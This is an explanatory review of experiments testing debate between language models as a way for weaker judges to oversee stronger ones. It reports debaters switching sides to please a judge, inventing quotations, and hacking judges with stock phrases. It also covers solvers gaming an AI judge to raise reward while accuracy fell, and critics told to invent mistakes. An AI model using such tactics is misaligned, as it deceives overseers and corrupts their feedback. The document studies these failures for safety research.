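Carro and colleagues tested whether language models' beliefs affect how they debate. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers began with 300 questions that had no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

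Because nobody can check a model's beliefs directly, the researchers looked for consistency. They asked each model every question five times, required a clear stance and took the most common one as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its stance, leaving 145. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak test of belief. A model could give the same answer repeatedly for many reasons other than believing it.

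Every model then debated every other model on each question. In one version of the experiment, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each argued both stances. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their original stance. The size of the difference depended on the model and the format. When the debaters took turns, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 if both argued for their own stances, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its own.

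Since the questions have no correct answer, these ratings measure persuasion, not judge accuracy. They also may not measure the effect of the debaters' beliefs. On a given question, the judge picked the same stance in about 84% of the simultaneous debates, whichever models argued for it, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own prior beliefs played a substantial role. The debaters also seem to have shared many views. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise.

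If the judge usually shares the debaters' own views, a model arguing for its own stance will usually win even if belief makes no difference to its arguments. For example, if all four models and the judge think a student shouldn't cheat in an exam, a model arguing against cheating is defending a stance that both it and the judge already hold. A better test would compare models that originally chose a stance with models that rejected it, when both defend that stance on the same question. The researchers would also have to allow for differences in the models' general skill.

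Nothing in the arguments suggests that models tried less hard when arguing against their own stance. Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite stances. It generally rated the argument against the debater's own stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Models also attacked their opponents more when arguing against their own stance.

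The researchers suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that debaters defending the less popular stance need more evidence and more attacks on the other side, and still lose when the judge already disagrees with them. Under both explanations, an argument can be better by these criteria and still be less persuasive.

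When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their original stance to please the judge and win. The researchers told them that the judge was someone likely to favour the opposite view, such as a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice. The models then switched sides much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. The judge was not playing this character and had instructions to be objective.

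Speaking order also affected who won. When debaters took turns, the second debater could answer the first in every round and had the last word. In five of the six pairings of models, the second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. An experiment in which honest debaters went second more often would therefore make honesty look more persuasive than it is.

Carro and colleagues argue that their results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Even if belief does make models more persuasive, this helps the judge only when the beliefs are true. Suppose that two copies of a model debate, and the answer that the model believes wins 70% of the time. If the model is right about 90% of the questions, the judge will be right 66% of the time:

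0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer can mislead a judge as effectively as one who lies. If the model is right about only 30% of the questions, the judge's accuracy falls to 42%, because the copy defending the correct answer usually argues against its own belief.

### When the dishonest debater concedes

Weak motivation is easiest to see when a debater concedes, as models trained to be honest sometimes did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4's weakness as a dishonest consultant in the New York experiment may have had a similar cause. A debater can also argue half-heartedly without conceding, for instance by making vague claims or leaving the opponent's best quotation unanswered.

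Researchers can tell models not to concede, as the New York team did with GPT-4. Carro and colleagues told their debaters in every round to defend their stance until the end. Khan and colleagues chose their instructions by measuring which ones helped debaters win more often, which discourages conceding because a debater who concedes normally loses. Choosing instructions by judge accuracy could have encouraged it. Khan and colleagues also gave each model a private space to think, where it could work out the weaknesses of its answer without revealing them to the judge.

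The choice of incorrect answer also matters, because a debater has little to say for an absurd one. This is a good reason to use the best distractor. But Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This made the answer key more reliable, but it also meant anyone who had read the story could tell the dishonest debater's answer was wrong. A model trained to be honest may have difficulty defending such an answer, no matter how good its instructions are.

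A few concessions can noticeably inflate judge accuracy. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of debates when the dishonest debater argues to the end. If that debater instead concedes in a random 30% of debates, accuracy rises to 79%:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

The judge is no better at detecting lies. If the debater concedes mostly when the lie would have failed anyway, the increase will be smaller.

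Concessions can also make debate look better compared with consultancy. In a debate, the judge is wrong only when the dishonest debater wins, so if dishonest debaters concede 30% of the time at random, 30% of all errors disappear. In consultancy, some errors come from disbelieving an honest consultant, and concessions by dishonest consultants do not prevent those. Suppose accuracy is 70% under both methods when no one concedes, and judges in consultancy believe 80% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones. If dishonest participants then concede 30% of the time, accuracy rises to 79% in debate but only 76% in consultancy. Debate would appear to have a three-point advantage even though the two methods work equally well when dishonest participants never concede.

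Concessions by dishonest debaters matter because debate is supposed to protect people from AI systems that may want to mislead them, and such a system would have no reason to concede. Excluding the conceded debates could make accuracy look too low, because the remaining debates would probably involve the incorrect answers that are easiest to defend. Repeating the conceded debates with a dishonest debater that keeps arguing would be a fairer test, as long as the replacement is about as skilled as the original.

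## Language models selected for persuasiveness

Michael and colleagues could vary their debaters' skill only by using different people, but language models are easier to adjust. Khan and colleagues made stronger and weaker debaters out of the same few models. They found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, while in consultancies a more persuasive expert made the judge less accurate.

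Khan and colleagues ran the experiments from November 2023 to January 2024 and won a best paper award for them at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The debaters were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the results only show how skill affected debates between models of that time.

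### Choosing the most persuasive draft

The easiest way to get a better debater was to use a better model, and the choice of model predicted a debater's rating better than anything else. To get several levels of skill from one model, Khan and colleagues used two methods that require no training.

The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model, also GPT-4-Turbo, picks the most persuasive of N drafts. It reads each draft, with the accurate quotations marked, next to a dummy reply that only asserts that the other answer is right. The dummy is needed because both debaters write at the same time, so there is no real reply yet. The preference model estimates the probability that the draft's answer is correct, and the draft with the highest probability goes into the debate.

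In one story, a man called Gorb claims to come from another planet, and the narrator thinks he is a fraud. A debater had to argue that the narrator does not admire Gorb. When a draft quoted the narrator sending Gorb away, the preference model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98%. When another draft quoted the narrator admitting that the trick was clever, which slightly helps the other side, the probability was 95.4%.

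The preference model has no access to the story, so it can only select drafts for how convincing they seem, not for whether they are true. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge, so the debaters' arguments were tested on the same model that would judge them.

The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques of an argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. Critics pointed out repeated or inaccurate quotations, passages that helped the opponent, and better passages the debater had missed. Dishonest debaters sometimes got advice they couldn't follow because the story contained nothing to support their answer, which made them concede more often. Khan and colleagues had to tell the critic to suggest a strategy that didn't need supporting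 quotations.

Showing the models examples was less useful. Claude 2.1 debated slightly better when it saw eight transcripts with the winner marked, but with 32 it did worse than with none. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on winning arguments by the New York debaters improved it, though not enough to match Claude 2.0.

### A tournament between twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by combining the four models with different numbers of drafts and critiques. Instead of playing all 190 possible pairings, they ran 40 matches over four rounds of a Swiss tournament, a chess format in which each round pairs players with similar results so far. Each match consisted of 582 debates, because the two debaters argued both sides of 291 questions. The judge read each debate twice, with the answers in a different order each time, because model judges often favour an answer for its position.

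The ratings are relative to Claude 2.1 writing a single draft, which is set at 0. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated 141, Claude 2.1 with four drafts 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts −60. Even with 16 drafts, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than Claude 2.1 with one, winning 42% of the debates between them.

Some matches were between versions of the same model that differed only in the number of drafts. These show most directly what selection adds.

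| Model | Drafts per argument | Win rate of the version with more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% |

With 582 debates per match, chance alone can move a win rate about four points away from 50%. The extra drafts clearly helped the two weaker models, but none of the three GPT-4-Turbo results is clearly different from an even match. Khan and colleagues say that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 drafts. They suspect that they lowered the quality by making the model write more randomly when it produced 32 drafts. But 16 drafts were hardly better than eight, and both versions used the same randomness setting, so the model may have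 stopped improving earlier.

Critiques helped less than drafts. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques won 50.4% of its debates against the plain version and 43.4% against the version with four drafts. A debater that combined four drafts with eight critiques lost to one that wrote eight drafts, even though the combination takes as much computation as writing 16 drafts. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

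### The correct-answer advantage

In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. Debaters with higher overall ratings made better arguments on both sides, but their advantage over lower-rated debaters was larger when they argued for the correct answer.

The self-play formula implies that a larger correct-answer advantage makes the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions not used in the tournament. Judge accuracy rose strongly with the debater's tournament rating. If the pattern holds, developers could make debates more truthful by rewarding debaters for winning, even on questions that nobody can answer.

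When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated, each writing 16 drafts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, a correct-answer advantage of about 200 points. The same judge was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between those two accuracies.

Because GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates, the result might have been specific to that model. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts, and accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings, but these weaker judges were less sensitive to skill. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight drafts won 18% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

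Changing the model that selected the drafts made more difference. When the selector was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater skill. Some of the benefit of selection may therefore come from choosing drafts that suit a particular judge. GPT-4-Base was also a poor selector, strongly biased toward whichever answer came first.

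The tournament can't fully separate persuasiveness from reading comprehension. GPT-4-Turbo is probably better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at both reading a story and arguing about it, and a debater that misreads the story will struggle to defend the truth. Best-of-N separates the two skills better because the same model reads the same story whether it writes one draft or sixteen. When Khan and colleagues compared only best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with win rate. But they tested only a few versions of each model, and the best GPT-4-Turbo debaters differed only slightly.

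### Why the same selection made consultancy worse

Khan and colleagues used the same methods to make consultants more persuasive, and judge accuracy fell. With the GPT-4-Turbo consultants most heavily selected for persuasiveness, the model judge was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If this judge accepted 95% of honest consultants' answers, it must have accepted 87% of dishonest consultants' answers.

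Selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues think this is because the models' training had already made them good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones. Writing many drafts gave them a chance to find deceptive approaches they would not normally use.

Another, simpler reason consultancy can get worse is that honest consultants have little room to improve when the judge already believes nearly all of them. This can happen even when selection improves lying and truth-telling equally. Suppose a judge believes 90% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones, so that accuracy is 75%. If selection multiplies the odds of being believed by four in both roles, the judge then believes 97% of honest consultants and 73% of dishonest ones, and accuracy falls to 62%.

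In self-play, equal improvements on both sides cancel out, so debate provides the stronger evidence that selection helped the truthful side more. A plausible explanation is that a deceptive argument works well on a judge who hears nothing else, but less well when the opponent also submits the most convincing of 16 drafts.

### Human judges

Khan and colleagues then replaced the model judges with people. They recruited 30, trained them for a week, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. They did not select judges by accuracy, since that would require an answer key. These judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. Some read a finished transcript, while others could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds.

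| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate. Judges of finished debates were at least 75% sure of an answer on about two thirds of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

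Debate led consultancy by ten points, as it had with the human debaters in New York. But the New York team found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 was the debater. The pilot experiments are evidence against selection for persuasiveness as the reason for the different result. In the first pilot, Khan and colleagues used an older GPT-4 that wrote only one draft per argument, and debate still beat consultancy. Across the pilots and the main test, people's accuracy with finished GPT-4 debates stayed between 86% and 92%, whether the debaters wrote one, four or sixteen drafts. Each experiment used new questions, so a small effect of selection could have gone unnoticed.

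Better instructions may have mattered more. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to explain the story in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second and answer criticism in the third. Without this advice, the models tended to repeat their own case. GPT-4 had the same weakness in the New York experiment, where judges gave it low ratings for how well it engaged with its opponent.

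Khan and colleagues also tested weaker debaters with human judges, collecting 519 judgments on 32 new questions. The debaters were Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16. People judged these debates less accurately than in any of the experiments with GPT-4, which is the best evidence in the study that debater skill matters to human judges. But their accuracy was about the same for both weaker debaters, although the two were 139 rating points apart and Claude 2.1 was only 62 points from GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them, so a model judge's rating of a debater may be a poor guide to how that debater will affect people.

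### Better debaters used better quotations

Within each family of models, the stronger debaters, which were the versions with more drafts or critiques, used more quotations that matched the story. Strong debaters also used longer quotations, while weak ones more often repeated themselves or invented passages. Claude models used the most quotations, but theirs were short.

Quoting more seems to help the honest debater more than the dishonest one. In one story, a boy, Eddie, goes on a hike with his friend Teena. The correct answer was that they look for uranium and eat lunch, and the incorrect one was that he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The dishonest debater quoted a real passage in which Eddie explains isotopes. The honest debater then quoted Teena's mother asking him for that explanation, which places the conversation at dinner, after the hike. The dishonest debater could only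 reply that the timing didn't matter. The judge was 85% sure of the correct answer.

When Khan and colleagues removed quotations, so that GPT-4-Turbo debaters could only write arguments, the judge became less accurate because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. When debaters could only quote, the judge was much more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the dishonest side on balance. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found that judges did no better when they saw the freelance writers' arguments as well as the quotations.

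If quotations alone work best, some apparent skill in arguing may be skill in finding evidence. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them natural to read and because real uses of language models will involve more than quoting.

The judge's instructions also helped make good evidence persuasive. Under the first version, invented quotations persuaded the model judge as readily as genuine ones. Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions until quotations that did not match the story counted against a debater. They gave the preference model similar instructions, so best-of-N favoured drafts with genuine quotations. A debater that learned to persuade the original judge might have learned to invent quotations. The link between skill and truth therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up the judge, though developers who use debate could set up their judges the same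 way.

People seemed to need less encouragement to care about quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilots, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

### How honest debaters lost

Khan and colleagues read every case in which a person had picked the wrong answer, and a case could have several causes. Their percentages are consistent with totals of 57 debates and 104 consultancies.

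| What went wrong | Debates (of 57) | Consultancies (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose its evidence poorly | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 25% | 11% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |

One debate was about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul is an alien looking for a source of meat, and the narrator, another alien, is scouting the place for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's explanation but attributed it to Paul. The honest debater objected, but used the same quotation about meat in all three rounds. Neither debater quoted the surrounding text that shows who is speaking, such as the narrator asking Paul what he is doing on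 Earth. The judge chose the false answer with 55% confidence.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters were far from optimal and that better ones would make human judges more accurate. That is reasonable for cases like this one, where a decisive passage existed. But their analysis, like the New York one, leaves out the mistakes of dishonest debaters, which more skill would also reduce.

Accuracy in debate also rose, from 88% to at least 95%, when Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's judgments of the same question and gave more weight to confident ones. Each judge had read a newly written debate on the question, so Khan and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' weaker performances.

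### Longer arguments and longer debates

Before the main tournament, Khan and colleagues noticed that rewriting an argument after a critique often made it longer, so they could not tell whether such arguments won because they were better or just longer. To test the effect of length, they ran a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings rose with length, and the model judge favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

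In the main tournament, they asked for about 100 words and rejected drafts with fewer than 70 or more than 150. Without these limits, a debater might have earned a high rating just by writing a lot. The limits only reduced this problem, since debaters that used critiques still wrote somewhat more than the others.

Khan and colleagues also extended some debates to six rounds, but GPT-4-Turbo was no more accurate as a judge than after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after two rounds. More rounds did improve accuracy in consultancy, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less willing to trust the consultant.

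Khan and colleagues infer that dishonest debaters become more persuasive as a debate goes on, possibly because honest debaters fail to find the best quotations. However, the probability that their preference model gave to dishonest drafts fell from round to round, while the probability for honest drafts rose. The preference model compared each draft with a dummy reply, whereas the judge saw a real opponent, which may explain some of the difference.

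These results also fit poorly with the New York team's view that the possibility of another round keeps debaters honest. However, models in a three-round debate know when it will end, so lengthening a fixed debate differs from letting the judge prolong it whenever a claim looks doubtful.

### Debaters trained to be honest

Khan and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that OpenAI had trained its models with human feedback, and Anthropic had trained Claude with Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on a written list of principles. Both kinds of training encourage honesty. The models therefore had far more practice giving true answers than defending false ones, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a false answer.

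The correct-answer advantage may arise because lying is harder than telling the truth, as Irving and colleagues argued, or because these particular models were bad at lying. Best-of-N should have partly compensated for weak lying by discarding the least persuasive drafts. Khan and colleagues found that dishonest drafts varied more in persuasiveness than honest ones, so there were many weak ones to discard. They acknowledge that debate may work less well with models that are inclined to deceive. Repeating the tournament with models trained to follow instructions but not to be honest would help to show which explanation is right.

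The main result also comes only from QuALITY. Valentine, a co-author, pointed this out and hoped others would test the link between ratings and accuracy on other tasks. Later work on tasks without a hidden text gave mixed results. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability* reports that accuracy rose with debater ratings after the judge had extra training, while *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* found no such rise. Fleming ran a small replication on the original kind of task without selecting for persuasiveness and found that debate still helped.

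Best-of-N is also a weak way to search for dishonest tactics, because it can only choose among drafts the model would already write. If a model uses an effective trick once in 1,000 drafts, a set of 16 drafts has a 1.6% chance of containing it. Training that rewards the model for winning could make it use the trick regularly.

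## Language models trained to win debates

Unlike best-of-N sampling, training changes the model itself. After each debate, it makes arguments like the winning one more likely and arguments like the losing one less likely. If a model starts out using a trick in one argument out of 1,000, and each round of training doubles the odds of that trick, the model will use it in about half of its arguments after ten rounds.

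The reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the model learns whatever wins debates. It may learn to present better evidence, or it may learn to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking or judge hacking. How well Irving and colleagues' proposal works depends on how often models exploit these errors.

### A first attempt at Anthropic

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) described training Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Models in earlier tests at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The reward was the logarithm of the judge's odds on the debater's answer. For example, if the judge was 88% sure of one answer, the argument for that answer earned about 2 points and the other argument lost about 2.

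Later versions of the debater generally had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, and choosing the best of several drafts raised the ratings further. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge using the answer key. On 500 questions from outside the training set, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a model that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The judge therefore improved, but these figures average over all the debaters, so they don't show that better debaters helped it. The debaters' ratings were not strongly linked to judge accuracy, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the limited abilities of models at the time.

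Before Radhakrishnan began training the judge, the debater learned to exploit it with stock phrases that swayed its decisions. The problem went away once Radhakrishnan trained the two together, but that kind of training requires questions with known answers.

### Self-play with a small model

Arnesen, Rein and Michael found the link that Radhakrishnan had looked for. Rein and Michael had worked on the human debates in New York. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the three researchers trained a small language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3. They first taught it to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates. About 78% came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters and the rest from the human debaters in New York.

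The model then debated against itself. In each debate, one side wrote two versions of its opening argument. The debate continued separately from each opening, and that side wrote two versions of its second argument each time. This produced four complete debates and three pairs of arguments to compare. An argument's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the debates that contained the argument.

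Suppose that the debates with one opening end with confidences of 90% and 70%, and those with the other opening end with 70% and 50%. The openings score 0.8 and 0.6. Training then pushes the model to prefer the first opening with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.8 − 0.6))) ≈ 0.80

If the scores had been 0.70 and 0.69, the probability would have been 0.52, so the model would have learned very little from a near-tie. The standard version of this method, direct preference optimization, records only which argument was better. Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, much like the leaderboard scores in New York. The resulting debater won only 41% of its debates against one rewarded for the confidence itself.

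The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on decisions by the human judges in both earlier studies. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. Unlike Radhakrishnan's judge, Arnesen's stayed the same while the debaters improved, and it was not trained on any of their debates.

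On 433 new questions, the fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate, a difference of about 270 Elo points. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points, an increase that chance alone would produce less than once in a million times.

That is a small increase for such a large gain in skill. Averaged over all versions of the debater, judges were right 77% of the time. A rise in accuracy from 75% to 79%, for instance, would mean that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew from about 190 points to about 230. Most of what the model learned must therefore have helped it equally whether it argued for the correct answer or the incorrect one.

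Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way. The judge believed the imitation-only consultant 36% of the time and the fully trained one about 50% of the time, but was no more accurate with the fully trained one. Khan and colleagues' judge was less accurate with stronger consultants, but Arnesen and colleagues point out that that judge agreed very readily, siding with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

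The two kinds of training also affected quotation differently. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the imitation-only version. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first.

To check whether the models had adapted to one particular judge, the researchers asked an ordinary GPT-4o to judge the transcripts. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge used in their training.

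Arnesen and colleagues also asked the imitation-only debater which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct one 66% of the time. Judges were right in 82.5% of the debates on the questions where it chose correctly and in 65.7% of the debates on the rest. The researchers use the choice as a measure of how difficult a question is. If the choice also reflects what the model believes, the correct answer usually won even when the debaters believed the wrong one, though less often than when they believed the correct one. Judges' accuracy on both groups of questions rose with training.

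### Was it the rebuttals?

To test whether refutation was what helped the judge, Arnesen and colleagues presented both sides of a question without letting them reply to each other. They used the trained consultants in three ways.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together (double consultancy) | 75% |
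| A debate | 77% |

Debate led ordinary consultancy by nine points, but seven of those points were available without debate. Averaging two separate judgments helps because a judge who trusts every consultant too much overrates both answers, and the errors cancel out. Reading the two cases together also lets the judge compare them directly.

Letting the debaters reply to each other in a second turn also had not made the judge more accurate. Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge paid little attention to their rebuttals. A published transcript suggests that the debaters were at least part of the problem. In a debate about why a family is travelling, both debaters open their second speech by claiming that the opponent has misinterpreted a character's words, which gives a judge who has not read the story little help in deciding who is right.

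An opponent can still make a difference during training. In a one-turn debate, the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in double consultancy, with one argument for each answer and no replies. Only the training differs. The debater has learned to win against a rival argument, while the consultant has learned to convince a judge who sees no other argument. The two models began equally useful to the judge. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate judgments than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant.

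Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so debaters gain less from making it. That would explain why the debaters learned to quote more. The result is limited to a small model, one kind of question and a judge without access to the story.

### A solver and a critic

The largest test so far used a different kind of debate, in which the judge could read the whole problem but was weaker at mathematics than the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge and its verdicts are the reward.

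One debater, the solver, wrote a solution, and the other, the critic, criticized it. The judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. Nobody assigned either debater an answer, so the critic was the honest debater when the solution was wrong and the dishonest one when it was right.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles, and each role supplied about half of the examples in every training batch. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

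The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. Critics also lost points for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both debaters could reason privately before writing.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two ways of training the solver alone. In one, the judge supplied the reward without hearing any criticism. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, and the result showed roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback. They measured progress against the answer key in all three conditions but used it for training only in the last.

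The measure of success also differs from that of the earlier studies. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. The critic may lie, and the method can still work as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

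### Accuracy over the course of training

When the judge rewarded the solver alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and stayed there.

| Training method | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic | Judge | 74.7% |
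| Solver alone | Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's feedback and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not fall afterwards. On a task without an answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot know when to stop training.

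The researchers evaluated the judge using the Matthews correlation coefficient rather than accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything becomes more accurate as the solver improves. The coefficient compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

For example, suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the incorrect ones is right 90% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.73. If the solver then learns to make the judge accept 74 of the correct solutions and 20 of the incorrect ones, the judge is still right 79% of the time, but the coefficient falls to 0.34. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, even though it solves no more problems correctly.

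In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the solver trained alone and remained stable for much longer when it faced a critic. The size of the benefit is less certain. The debate figure combines four training runs with different word limits or instructions, the judge-only figure combines three, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

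To keep debate training stable, the researchers also made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the usual size and used only half of the examples to train the solver's first answer. Both changes slow exploitation as well as learning, so they may explain some of the delay before the judge's performance declined. A solver trained alone at the same slow rate would make a fairer comparison.

To see when the debaters stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly different stages of training, because the win rate in self-play can stay stable while both improve at the same pace. The critic clearly improved only for about the first 25% of training, and the solver for about the first 40%. The researchers don't know why the accuracy of debate levelled off below what the answer key made possible.

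Letting the solver rebut the criticism helped only when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the usual judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A solver trained alone then exploited the judge fastest, adding a critic slowed this down, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the usual judge and no rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues' judge, a strong model, also gained nothing from a second turn, so replies may matter most to judges that cannot work out the answer on their own.

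### Rewards against instructions

The experiment also tests motivation directly, because Kenton and colleagues gave some debaters instructions that conflicted with their reward. The researchers usually told the critic that its main duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions, but a critic that did so gave up most of its reward. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Instructing the critic to make the strongest possible case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

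Rewards also overcame instructions to do badly. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers, which greatly reduced their accuracy at first. Those trained without a critic learned to ignore the instruction in about the first 20% of training. With or without a critic, the solvers eventually reached a similar peak accuracy to solvers with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

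Dishonest instructions to the critic had a more lasting effect. When the researchers told a critic to lead the handicapped judge to the wrong conclusion, the critic invented mistakes throughout training because the judge kept believing it. The judge performed worse, but the solver still became about as accurate as usual.

Earlier experiments with existing models could not show whether a dishonest debater gave up because it lacked the skill or the motivation to lie. Here the same model stopped conceding when it was rewarded for winning. However, an instruction is a weak form of motivation. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and did not try models that had learned to deceive in earlier training.

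### Finding mistakes and convincing the judge

In the main experiment, the critic stopped improving early. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether it had reached the limit of its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so they stopped training the solver and used the answer key to train the critic in two separate ways.

In one version, the critic only had to say whether a solution was correct, and it earned a reward for right answers. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it earned a reward for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking incorrect ones. Its reward rose only slowly in this second version.

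The critic could evidently learn to recognise a wrong answer but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked. They did not test these explanations, and they warn that the rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable.

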